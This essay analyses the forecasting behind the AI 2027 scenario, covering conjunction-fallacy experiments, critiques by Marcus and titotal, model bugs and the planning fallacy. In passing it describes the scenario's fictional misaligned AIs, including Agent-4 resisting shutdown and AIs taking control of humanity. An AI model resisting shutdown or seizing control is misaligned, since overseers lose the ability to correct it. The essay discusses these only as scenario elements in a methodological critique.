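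Kahneman and Hertwig agreed to test their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. No student saw both the conjunction and its parts. In the first experiment, one group estimated on average that 25 were bank tellers, and another that 40 were "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that some people took the second phrase to mean everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist. His clearer wordings eliminated the error when students had nothing else to estimate, but it returned when they also had to rank and estimate five other categories. The two men still disagreed about what the results meant.

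A later replication with more people in each group mostly supported Kahneman. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered online test with 1,032 people. On average, participants guessed that 10 in 100 people were bank tellers but 19 in 100 were both bank tellers and feminists, and the clearer wording made no difference. The error didn't appear with every description, though. The same participants guessed that 18 in 100 people like James, a bohemian college dropout, were Republicans and 15 in 100 were both Republicans and artists.

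Some people make the error even without a personality sketch. In one task, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag of two blue chips and eight red ones, a 20% chance. A two-person team wins only if both members draw blue. One member draws from the same mix and the other from a bag of eight blue chips and two red ones, so the team's chance is 16%. Marshall and Meins's *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 29% of adults thought the team would win. In the paper's own three studies, adults who made more mistakes with the chips also tended to make more when judging people. Thinking aloud reduced errors about people but not about chips. If people make the error even when they can see the odds, the meaning of a word can't fully explain it.

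The Istanbul result is fairly safe from the argument about language, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in his 2007 essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. Each forecaster saw only one of the two events, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The forecasters also gave percentages rather than judging which of two stories sounded better. However, this was one small study, and almost everybody considered the events very unlikely.

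Hertwig and Gigerenzer's point about language may apply better to AI 2027 than to the Istanbul example. The AI 2027 team wanted their story to be plausible. A reader who takes "plausible" to mean that one scene follows convincingly from another can agree that it is plausible without estimating a probability. She makes a mistake if she later remembers that judgment as an estimate of how likely the story was.

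### The effect of imagining something

Other experiments tested how imagining an outcome affects people's expectations of it, whether or not the outcome is a conjunction. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but didn't change how many wins they predicted. Carroll also asked some people to explain the imagined event, but this had no additional effect.

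Koehler (1991) reviewed the studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed a mechanism. To imagine or explain something, people have to treat it as true for a while and see how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they look for different evidence, weigh it differently, and neglect the alternatives. Koehler thought any task that makes people treat a possibility as true would raise their confidence in it and lower their confidence in the alternatives.

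Writing AI 2027 was that kind of task and lasted more than a year, so its authors were more exposed to the effect than a reader who spends an afternoon on the story. The little evidence about how it affected them is mildly reassuring. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when work began, and that the median had moved later by the time they published. Imagining 2027 for a year didn't stop Kokotajlo from moving his estimate later, though nobody can know what he would have concluded without the exercise. The team's habit of discarding drafts and starting again may also have weakened the effect, if the drafts differed enough.

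An experimenter could easily measure the effect on readers by copying the Istanbul design. One group would estimate the probability that AI escapes human control by 2030, and another would answer the same question after reading the scenario. A higher estimate in the second group wouldn't prove that the story had misled them, since they would also have read the scenario's arguments. The experiment would therefore need a third group who read the arguments without the plot.

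### The objection as critics make it

People who worry about AI were making this objection to each other long before AI 2027. Yudkowsky ends his account of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. In an example much like AI 2027, his follow-up essay, *Burdensome Details*, imagines somebody describing a slide into nanotechnological war, in which China refuses to abide by an international agreement and an arms race follows. Yudkowsky asks how the speaker knows it will be China. He recommends asking where each detail came from, because each one makes the whole story less probable.

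Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, applied the objection to AI 2027 in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. He says the story reminds him of Linda, since people love vivid scenarios and are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He thinks it uses narrative technique where it should have used forecasting. He describes the plot as "a house of improbable longshots", including reliable agents, new forms of AI memory, particular political decisions and machines with particular motives. He says a serious analysis would have given each a probability.

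Marcus supposes that the story needs eight longshots to come true. He gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance that we will all be replaced within a decade by tame, human-like creatures (a detail from the race ending) is "indistinguishable from zero".

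His request is good, and the AI Futures Project only partly meets it. Its supplements give probabilities for the dates and the speed, but not for the political steps or misalignment. His calculation is much weaker, because its result depends almost entirely on the assumption he made for simplicity. Here is the same eight-step story with other assumptions.

| First step | Each later step, given those before | Whole story |
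|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 5% | 50% | 1 in 2,560 |
| 5% | 80% | 1 in 95 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 in 10 |

It is odd to assume that the steps in this story are independent. Its central claim is that an AI that is good at research brings the next advance closer, so Agent-2 makes Agent-3 more likely and Agent-3 makes Agent-4 more likely. Someone who thinks this claim is wrong should give it a low probability once, rather than lowering the story's probability for the same reason at every step. But progress in coding does little to make it more likely that an AI has bad goals or that a committee ignores the warnings, so a critic can fairly multiply in the probabilities of those steps.

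Marcus also treats late arrival in two ways, saying first that a missed longshot pushes back the rest of the timetable, and later that the whole scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen. A delay is enough to make the exact story false, but it barely changes the probability of reaching the same outcome by some path, unless people use the extra time well. That probability matters more than the probability of the tame creatures, which is probably near zero. Marcus says he can't promise that AGI won't arrive within ten years, and that we wouldn't be ready if it did.

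The figure lost its qualifications as it spread. Future Scouting's newsletter piece *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* gives it, under the heading "Probabilistic failure", as the probability of the whole scenario and omits the assumption of independence.

A reader who liked the story makes a more useful version of the objection. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* goes through the story scene by scene and finds that most scenes are sober extrapolations of the one before, but that the plot jumps in three or four places. For example, the reader asks why AI should make OpenBrain's research 50% faster in early 2026 rather than 10% faster, when organisations mostly struggle with deciding what to build. The scene in which most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute seems fairly plausible to the reader, but decades too early.

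Estimating the conditional probability of each step shows which steps most affect the probability of the whole story. Suppose a story has ten steps, of which six are 95% likely given those before and four are larger jumps, each only 30% likely. The whole story is then 0.6% likely. Making the six safe steps certain would raise that only to 0.8%, but raising the four jumps to 60% would raise it to nearly 10%. A critic therefore does more by showing that a single jump is unlikely than by listing thirty doubtful details.

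Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, distinguishes the exact story from the outcome more clearly than most. In *The AI 2027 Scenario* (The NESS, 2026), he calls the story a worst case and one possibility among many, and doesn't think it likely. He also finds its basic elements "all individually plausible" and can't rule out something like it happening eventually. He suggests that critics of the dates add twenty years, and asks whether that makes them feel much better. The objection counts slightly against him, since elements can each be plausible and still be very unlikely to all occur together. But he is worried about the outcome, and the improbability of one story doesn't remove that worry.

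### "Every real future is improbable too"

The simplest reply to the objection is that many unlikely concrete things will happen however the world turns out. Daniel Filan made this point to Eli Lifland on AXRP, and Lifland agreed. They are right, since an accurate history of any year would have looked absurdly specific if written in advance. The low probability of the exact story can't count against AI 2027 in particular, because a month-by-month story in which AI progress stalls would be just as improbable, so the fair comparison is between stories with the same amount of detail.

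The reply that "something unlikely always happens" works better for some details than for others. It is a fair defense of the exact committee vote, because the story would change little if the vote were 7–3 instead of 6–4. But the plot changed a good deal when Steven Veld gave OpenBrain two close rivals and made Agent-4 resist being shut down. Readers are supposed to learn something from the number of leading companies, so the reply doesn't excuse a wrong assumption about it.

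Tversky and Kahneman give the scenario's authors some support. They note that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" can be a more valuable forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although it is more likely to be wrong. A forecaster has to trade the chance of being right against how much she tells you. That justifies giving details, but only for someone who remembers that they make the forecast less likely to be right.

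### Many paths to the same place

Defenders also say that these scenarios were never meant to predict events exactly. Lifland made this argument about the end of the race scenario, telling AXRP that the result is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. He said the team chose a biological weapon because the story needed some mechanism, and that the AIs will have others if that one is impossible.

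If there are twenty separate paths to an outcome, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together, their probabilities add up to a 20% chance of the outcome, even though each individual story is 99% likely to be false. Showing that the biological weapon path would fail still leaves the other nineteen.

This argument works well for the last step of AI 2027 and less well for the rest. "Overdetermined" applies once misaligned AIs are running everything, and most of the disagreement is about whether that will happen. Changing the mechanism can also change the outcome. *Most Questionable Details* suggests that the AIs could have destroyed the nuclear submarines, persuaded people to leave the most valuable land and then ignored them. Humans would still lose control in that case, but they would survive.

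The gist of the story is also a conjunction, because it still needs AI to take over coding by about 2027, the takeoff to be fast, the AI to have the wrong goals and people to fail to stop it. On the authors' own figures, the first two together have a probability of about 10%. Someone who defends AI 2027 by pointing to the many other paths is largely no longer defending its dates.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

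Yudkowsky, who had warned about burdensome details, later warned about the opposite mistake, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. You can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. He thought people who did this made several errors. They fail to imagine properly that the earlier stages have already happened, so they give the later ones probabilities that are too low. They are reluctant to write down 98% even when it is right. They also overlook routes that skip a stage.

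His example was Nate Silver, the election forecaster. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong. But surviving the first four stages would have shown that a candidate was much stronger than people thought, so 50% would have been too low for the fifth.

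Multiplying the probabilities of a list of requirements can make opposite outcomes both look unlikely. For advanced AI to stay safely under control, its developers may have to find a reliable way to align it, notice when the method fails, prevent theft, resist pressure to hurry and do several other things. If there are ten such requirements and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is about 11%. Ten requirements for an AI takeover, also at 80% each, give the same result. The two lists can't both be close to complete, because together they leave 78% of the probability for paths that neither describes, such as one where a developer fails two of the requirements but gets lucky.

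The term "multiple-stage fallacy" is easy to misuse, though. Multiplying is still the correct way to get the probability of a chain of events, and if every such calculation could be dismissed as a fallacy, no long scenario could be criticized as improbable. The charge is fair against Marcus's eight longshots, because he assumed they were independent and didn't consider other routes, but it wouldn't be fair against someone who estimated how likely each jump in AI 2027 was, given everything before it, and still got a low probability for the gist.

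### What a story leaves unsaid

Some defenders reply that if people overrate the probability of what a story describes, they must underrate what nobody has described to them, and that until recently hardly anyone had described how AI might take over. This argument has a basis in support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. The theory holds that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, and that splitting a description into parts usually raises the total probability they assign. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates added up to 73%.

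Studies of fault trees had found something similar. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with a branch for all other problems. They showed a different group the same diagram with several of the main branches removed. The probability assigned to the "other" branch should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, since it now covered the removed causes, but the second group put it at 14%.

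So a reader who has only read that "AI might escape human control" may well underestimate how likely that is, and a detailed story could move her estimate closer to the truth. The Istanbul forecasters who hadn't been thinking about Poland may have been in the same position. This is the best psychological argument for writing scenarios like AI 2027.

But the same findings apply to everything that AI 2027 leaves out, including other ways for AI to take over and the many dull ways in which nothing of the kind happens by 2027, such as a shortage of chips or agents that stay unreliable. Few of these would make much of a story alone, but together they had most of the probability even in the authors' own forecasts. A reader who knows only one scenario is likely to underrate the others, much as people underrated the missing faults in the car.

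The two endings may make this worse. When people know little about a question, they tend to spread their belief evenly over the options they see. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* describes how Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated this in 2003 by slightly changing how the same problem divided up the possibilities. AI 2027 offers readers a race and a slowdown, both of which come after an intelligence explosion in 2027. Readers can't choose an ending in which the explosion hasn't happened yet.

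## The objection that the dates and figures are falsely precise

A writer can give a precise date while thinking it very unlikely to be right, because precision is how exact a statement is and confidence is how likely you think it is to be true. AI 2027 has the superhuman coder arrive in March 2027, although Lifland's own 80% range for it ran from 2026 to some time after 2050. A month-by-month scenario has to date each event, however unsure its writers are.

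An exact date in a story becomes false precision if readers think that somebody calculated it and that the calculation is accurate to within a month or so.

AI 2027 gives many exact figures. In its scenario for 2026, OpenBrain's computers draw 6 gigawatts at peak, the company spends $40 billion on computing, and AI takes up 2.5% of America's power capacity (33 gigawatts out of 1.34 terawatts, according to the side panel). China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and sends over 80% of its new chips to a single site. The stock market rises 30%, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

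The team extrapolated the figures for chips and power from existing trends. Nobody has a trend line for the size of a protest, so the team presumably chose 10,000 because it seemed plausible. Readers can't tell the extrapolated figures from the guesses unless they open the footnotes and supplements.

The AI Futures Project does warn people. It says in the foreword that it has set itself "an impossible task", and in the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork". But on its *Research* page it says that the scenario "relies on several key forecasts" and offers "the detailed research supporting these predictions". Someone who read that would reasonably conclude that the team had worked out the date first and written the story around it. (The same page puts superintelligence in 2028, although the race ending reaches it in December 2027, which suggests that the team didn't take the month too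 seriously.)

### Forty-five months to infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed criticism of Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast, which is behind the date. He went through the forecast, including its code, but did not address the plot.

The simpler of its two models extrapolates "time horizons". METR, which tests AI systems, gives AIs a range of tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. An AI has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people 15 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had that horizon in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder, how fast it was doubling, and whether the doublings would speed up. Then they ran a simulation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges they thought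 plausible.

Lifland's range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs went from one month to 1,200 years. The range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, with 4.5 in the middle. But two of the numbers had no range. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, and in the runs where the doublings sped up (45% of Lifland's and 40% of Jurkovic's), each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the one before.

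That second choice has a strange consequence. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Call the total time for all the doublings S. Everything after the first doubling is the same series again at 90% of the length, so

S = 4.5 + 0.9 × S

and S is 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. (If you ask the formula for the horizon in 2030, it returns a number involving the square root of minus one.) The starting horizon doesn't appear in the equation, so it makes no difference to when the curve becomes infinite.

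The table below shows how that changes the forecast if a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years, Lifland's middle estimate. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out AI's effect on research, which the full model includes.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
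| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, and with shrinking doublings it costs eight extra months.

A Reddit user tried this on the actual simulation. With a start of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because more than half the runs didn't use shrinking doublings. That makes the test less damning, but it's still odd that the most likely date depends so little on how capable AI is now.

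The AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), accepts the arithmetic but argues against changing the starting horizon alone. It says that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If doublings get shorter as AI improves, a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time. By that logic, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would start with a doubling time of about 16 years and need roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This seems to me a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be shorter by 10% rather than by some other amount.

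The choice of 10% matters a lot. With the other settings in the table unchanged, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, 51 months if it is 5% shorter, and 28 months if it is 15% shorter. Lifland told AXRP that the team had set the number crudely, because it "seems roughly reasonable", and had put no uncertainty on it.

Lifland later tried to do better by estimating how hard various jumps in task length are compared with each other, without looking at what his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. In the original formula, task length would become infinite in 64 months at 7% and in 15 months at 30%. He says he doesn't consider this very strong evidence.

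The fixed start of 15 minutes did much less harm. The authors replied, correctly, that uncertainty about it wouldn't have a large effect. If the true figure had been 30 minutes, the forecast would have shifted by at most one doubling time, or 4.5 months.

### Elaborate models with little behind them

Titotal objected more broadly that the forecast was far more complicated than the data could support. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points METR had at the time, and they fitted about equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, when the other has reached only a few months. He then drew six curves, none of which he endorsed, giving each a plausible excuse for trusting some data points over others. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrived in less than a year, in about ten years or never.

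The full model had at least nine adjustable numbers, many of which came from the forecasters' judgment. One critic argued that extra numbers of this kind can make a forecast look better supported than it is, and make it easy for modellers to slip in the answer they already expected.

The forecast's second model originally showed readers a fitted curve where it relied on guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted the curve to past scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also prepared, and it projected that AI would match the best humans in 2026. But the simulation used dates that the two forecasters had chosen themselves, with an 80% range of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Titotal wrongly accused them of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then retracted the accusation. The authors replied that the curve had informed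 their estimates, reworded the text to make that clear, and more or less agreed that the RE-Bench part had no point.

The FutureSearch forecasters put their own numbers into this second model. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that the model's median was 2027 with Jurkovic's settings, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. They all used the same equations and much the same data, so the five-year spread came from their different judgments. FutureSearch also remarks that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

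Titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he objects to people attaching them to a short story, promoting the result as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it. Before acting on a model, he wants either a strong theoretical reason to believe it or a good match with past data, and he thinks this one has neither. He declined to offer his own forecast because it would probably be shaky too. He advises making plans that would work however AI turns out.

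### What the authors accepted and what they didn't

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The most important mistake titotal found concerned how much AI speeds up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Lifland's settings put research at 1.1 times normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end. He meant the extra speed above normal to grow at a constant percentage rate, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a total speed of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead applied constant percentage growth to the total speed, which gives 3.06. Fixing this bug made the model's median date nine months later.

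The corrections that the two critics prompted, and a few that the team found itself, moved the median date in the time-horizon model with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. They cut the model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

That is a shift of 27 months in a model offered in support of a story that names the month. But the correction fell well within the model's published 80% range of 2025 to 2039, so anyone who had looked at the range instead of the median had little reason to be surprised. Lifland's own overall median had been 2030 from the beginning, because he expected factors the model left out to cause delays more often than not. His judgment held up better than his model, which reflects well on him as a forecaster but raises the question of how much the model added.

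Lifland answers in the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The team says it never asked anyone to trust the model completely. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. She is betting on AI timelines whether or not she writes down a number. He also finds advice to prepare for extreme uncertainty hard to follow without numbers. One person might take it to mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, another might take it to mean giving some weight to company executives who expect AGI soon, and they would make very different plans.

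*The practical value of flawed models*, another reader's reply, accepts most of titotal's technical criticism but finds him much too confident in his philosophical conclusions. But a commenter under the critique argued that a bad model can be worse than none, citing *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper used to justify austerity in Europe that became much less convincing after a spreadsheet error was corrected.

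I think Lifland is right that the law student needs a number, but it doesn't have to be a specific month. It would help her to know whether the chance of AGI before she graduates is nearer 10% or 50%, which she can learn from the probability distribution. His argument is a good defense of publishing the supplement, but it is weaker for readers who only saw the story.

The team also rejects titotal's view that it gave accelerating doublings too much weight, and now thinks it gave them too little. It argues that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady pace can never reach. METR had made the same argument. If this is correct, the doublings must eventually speed up, but the argument doesn't establish when or by how much.

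On AXRP, Filan asked Lifland whether a forecast by somebody with different intuitions would be just as legitimate if it also fitted the past data well but its curve became infinite in 2045. Lifland called this "an unavoidable problem currently" and said it would remain one until people agreed on a trend to extrapolate. In December 2025 the team added a disclaimer that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". This conceded a good part of the objection, but the disclaimer would have been more useful in April, when most people were reading the scenario.

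### The graph that didn't come from the model

The AI 2027 website also had a graph of time horizons, which plotted past AI models and a curve rising through them to tasks of several years by March 2027. Titotal noticed that the curve didn't match the forecast. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that he hadn't produced the curve with the model and had meant it to give a rough sense of the trend. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

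Some months later the team discovered that the curve also didn't match its caption. The code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. Doubling the logarithm might take the horizon from 16 times some starting length to 256 times, which is four ordinary doublings. As a result, the curve rose faster in 2025 than nearly all of the model's runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, though it was at about the same level as those runs by the start of 2027.

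By then, people had been using the graph to test the scenario. When OpenAI's new models fell near the curve in the spring of 2025, Scott Alexander said the result seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo also posted the comparison, though he said it was far too early to tell.

The team apologised for the bug. Lifland had planned to replace the sketch with a real run of the model but ran out of time. The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the mistake understated the case for short timelines, because AI that kept up with the drawn curve was ahead of the model's typical run. That's true, but it doesn't do much to answer the objection about precision, because people were checking new data against a line that didn't come from any forecast. The response also concedes that the graph "may have communicated more precision than we intended".

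### Which came first

The team chose the year in the story before it built the timelines model that it published, so fixing the model did not change the story.

Kokotajlo later went back over the order of events with Lifland. The scenario's year came from his median in early 2024, which he based on arguments about training AIs to do longer tasks and on a crude early version of what became the second timelines model. Later modelling and new evidence moved that median, but the team didn't change the story. Pushing it back a year wouldn't have changed the implications, and the date would be "annoying to change", as Alexander put it in the Astral Codex Ten launch post.

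Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and had seen many drafts, went further and doubted that the curve-fitting had shaped the beliefs of almost anyone involved. He compared it to a rough calculation that a blogger does mid-post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. Kokotajlo called this somewhat accurate but thought it gave the models too little credit. Lifland estimates that the timelines supplement got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team sent the supplement to everyone who received the scenario's later drafts, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it.

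This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks titotal refuted AI 2027 by finding bugs in its code. The story didn't depend on the code, so it can survive the corrections. But the answer strengthens the charge of false precision, because that charge is about whether readers would think the date had been derived. Someone in the same discussion reported that most of the people outside AI research they had talked to about AI 2027 were extremely surprised to hear that the supplements hadn't generated the story. This is only one person's report, and Kokotajlo objected that the models had played a real part, but their surprise is what you would expect from people who had read the *Research* page. Habryka wondered whether it would have been better to leave the supplements out.

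Kokotajlo says that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible, so the model could at least have led them to drop the date. But it wasn't a very demanding check, because the people who had chosen the year also chose most of the model's settings, and its 80% range with Lifland's settings was 14 years wide. A range that wide was unlikely to exclude 2027, 2030 or 2035.

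### Three methods and one forecaster

Lifland made his first repairs in May 2025, before titotal published. He moved the medians of his two models to 2029 and 2030 and put a range on the 10%. In December 2025 the team released a new model that combined timelines and takeoff. It dropped RE-Bench, started its simulation in the past so that people could compare it with what had happened, and came with a website where anybody could change the settings. It also accounted for diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In the old model, progress doubled whenever AI doubled researchers' productivity. Lifland told AXRP that leaving out diminishing returns was one of the big reasons the old model's dates had been too early.

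The new model still used time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. This was awkward because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 the team added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and relies on a guess about how high it will be when the automated coder arrives. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes the programmers at an AI company.

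A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already makes programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubles every 5 months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about the spring of 2028.

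This is much easier to follow and to argue with than the 2025 model, and it shows clearly how much depends on the first number. Anthropic staff's answers averaged 4 in a survey, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

| Uplift today | Time until an uplift of 20, if the extra speed doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|
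| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 13 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 months |
| 1.04 (low end of the METR study) | 44 months |

Kokotajlo ran the full model with each of the three methods in turn and was struck that he got nearly the same date each time. He says he guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and he counts the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

It would be a strong reason if the methods were independent. Suppose each of three estimates is typically off by two years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the three will typically be off by about 14 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, meaning the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, the average will typically be off by about 22 months, which is hardly better than a single estimate.

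The three methods measure different things, so their dates could have diverged if, for example, test scores had kept rising while revenue stalled. But all three feed into the same larger model, with the same assumptions about computing power and about how AI speeds up research. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for both uplift and revenue. Most importantly, Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, including the level of each measure at which the automated coder arrives, and he already had a date in mind. Even without doing any calculations, he could have felt that one revenue figure was about right and another was too high. The team acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. It says it tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland had seen the simplified uplift method's result before he set his own inputs.

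A better test would have different people set the inputs for each method without knowing the others' answers. The nearest available test is to compare forecasters who use the same model. In a comment on the August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AI that beats top human experts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and Kokotajlo said it was causing him increasing angst. The dates from Kokotajlo's three methods are much closer to one another than his forecast is to Lifland's, as you would expect if the dates depend more on who chooses the inputs than on which trend they extrapolate.

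The team also admitted in August that it hadn't been clear what its dates meant. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for things like governments slowing AI down, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed that no such slowdown would happen. From then on, all the forecasts would be for when AI could arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible.

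## Why a story made of most likely steps can run too fast

The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next. A major setback is unlikely in any given month, but at least one usually happens over three years. A writer who always picks the most likely next event can therefore leave out delays without meaning to, and reach the ending well before its most likely date.

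One reader of AI 2027 illustrated the problem with a computer that colours each dot of an image at random, with a 51% chance of black and a 49% chance of white. The most likely image is completely black, but nearly all the images the computer produces are about half white. Someone guessing the more likely colour of each dot would say "black" every time and never predict an image like the ones the computer actually produces.

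### Five stages of about six months

The same thing happens with dates. Suppose a milestone requires five stages in sequence, each with a median length of 6 months. A stage can finish a few months early or run over by a year, so its possible lengths are skewed. A common way to describe this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.6, a stage takes between 3.3 and 10.9 months about two-thirds of the time.

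The mode of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e to the power of minus sigma squared:

6 × e^(−0.36) ≈ 4.2 months

A writer who gives each of the five stages its most likely length, 4.2 months, therefore puts the milestone about 21 months away. But if the stages are independent, the most likely total is about 32 months and the median is about 34. The chance of finishing within 21 months is only about 4%.

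The story can run too fast because each stage has a 73% chance of taking longer than its most likely length, and a bad overrun adds more time than a quick stage can save. Any one stage has only a 29% chance of taking more than twice its most likely length, so a writer going stage by stage would never include an overrun that large. But there is an 82% chance that at least one of the five stages will have one.

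Using the median for each stage only partly fixes the problem. Five medians add up to 30 months, but the chance of finishing by then is only about one in three. Averages do add up correctly. The occasional very long stage raises the average to 7.2 months, so the average total is five times that, or 36 months.

The 4% figure depends on the stages being independent. Suppose instead that one unknown fact, such as how much computing power it takes to improve AI, determines the length of all five, so that if one stage takes twice its median, they all do. The total is then five times the length of one stage, so its most likely value is five times 4.2 months, which is the 21 months in the story.

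| Correlation between the stages (in the logarithms of their lengths) | Most likely total | Median total | Chance of finishing within 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 months | 34 months | 4% |
| 0.5 | 26 months | 32 months | 18% |
| Perfect | 21 months | 30 months | 27% |

Even with perfect correlation, there is a 73% chance that the milestone comes later than the story has it.

AI 2027 probably belongs in the middle of the table. Lifland told AXRP that the time until AI automates coding and the speed of the takeoff afterwards are "quite correlated", because both depend on how much ability a given amount of computing power and research produces. If a company automates coding within a year, it evidently needed little of either, and it will probably need less for the later milestones too. But a war over Taiwan could delay AI even if the research turned out to be easy. Nobody has measured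 how much of the likely delay comes from shared causes, so the size of the error in a story like this one is unknown.

The authors' fivefold range for the pace of 2027 is skewed in the same way. At five times the speed, twelve months of progress would take about ten weeks, saving less than ten months. At a fifth of the speed, it would take five years, adding four years.

### The planning fallacy

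People make a similar mistake about their own work. In 1871 British Columbia agreed to join Canada on condition that a railway reach the Pacific coast by 1881. After an economic depression and political changes, the builders did not finish it until 1885. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) give this example in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* before describing what happened when they asked students about much smaller projects.

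In the first study, 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Ontario predicted when they would hand them in. They also predicted the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

| Assumption | Average prediction | Share who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as it could | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
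| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as it could | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

They actually took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The predictions had some value, since students who expected to take longer generally did. But more than half missed even their worst-case date.

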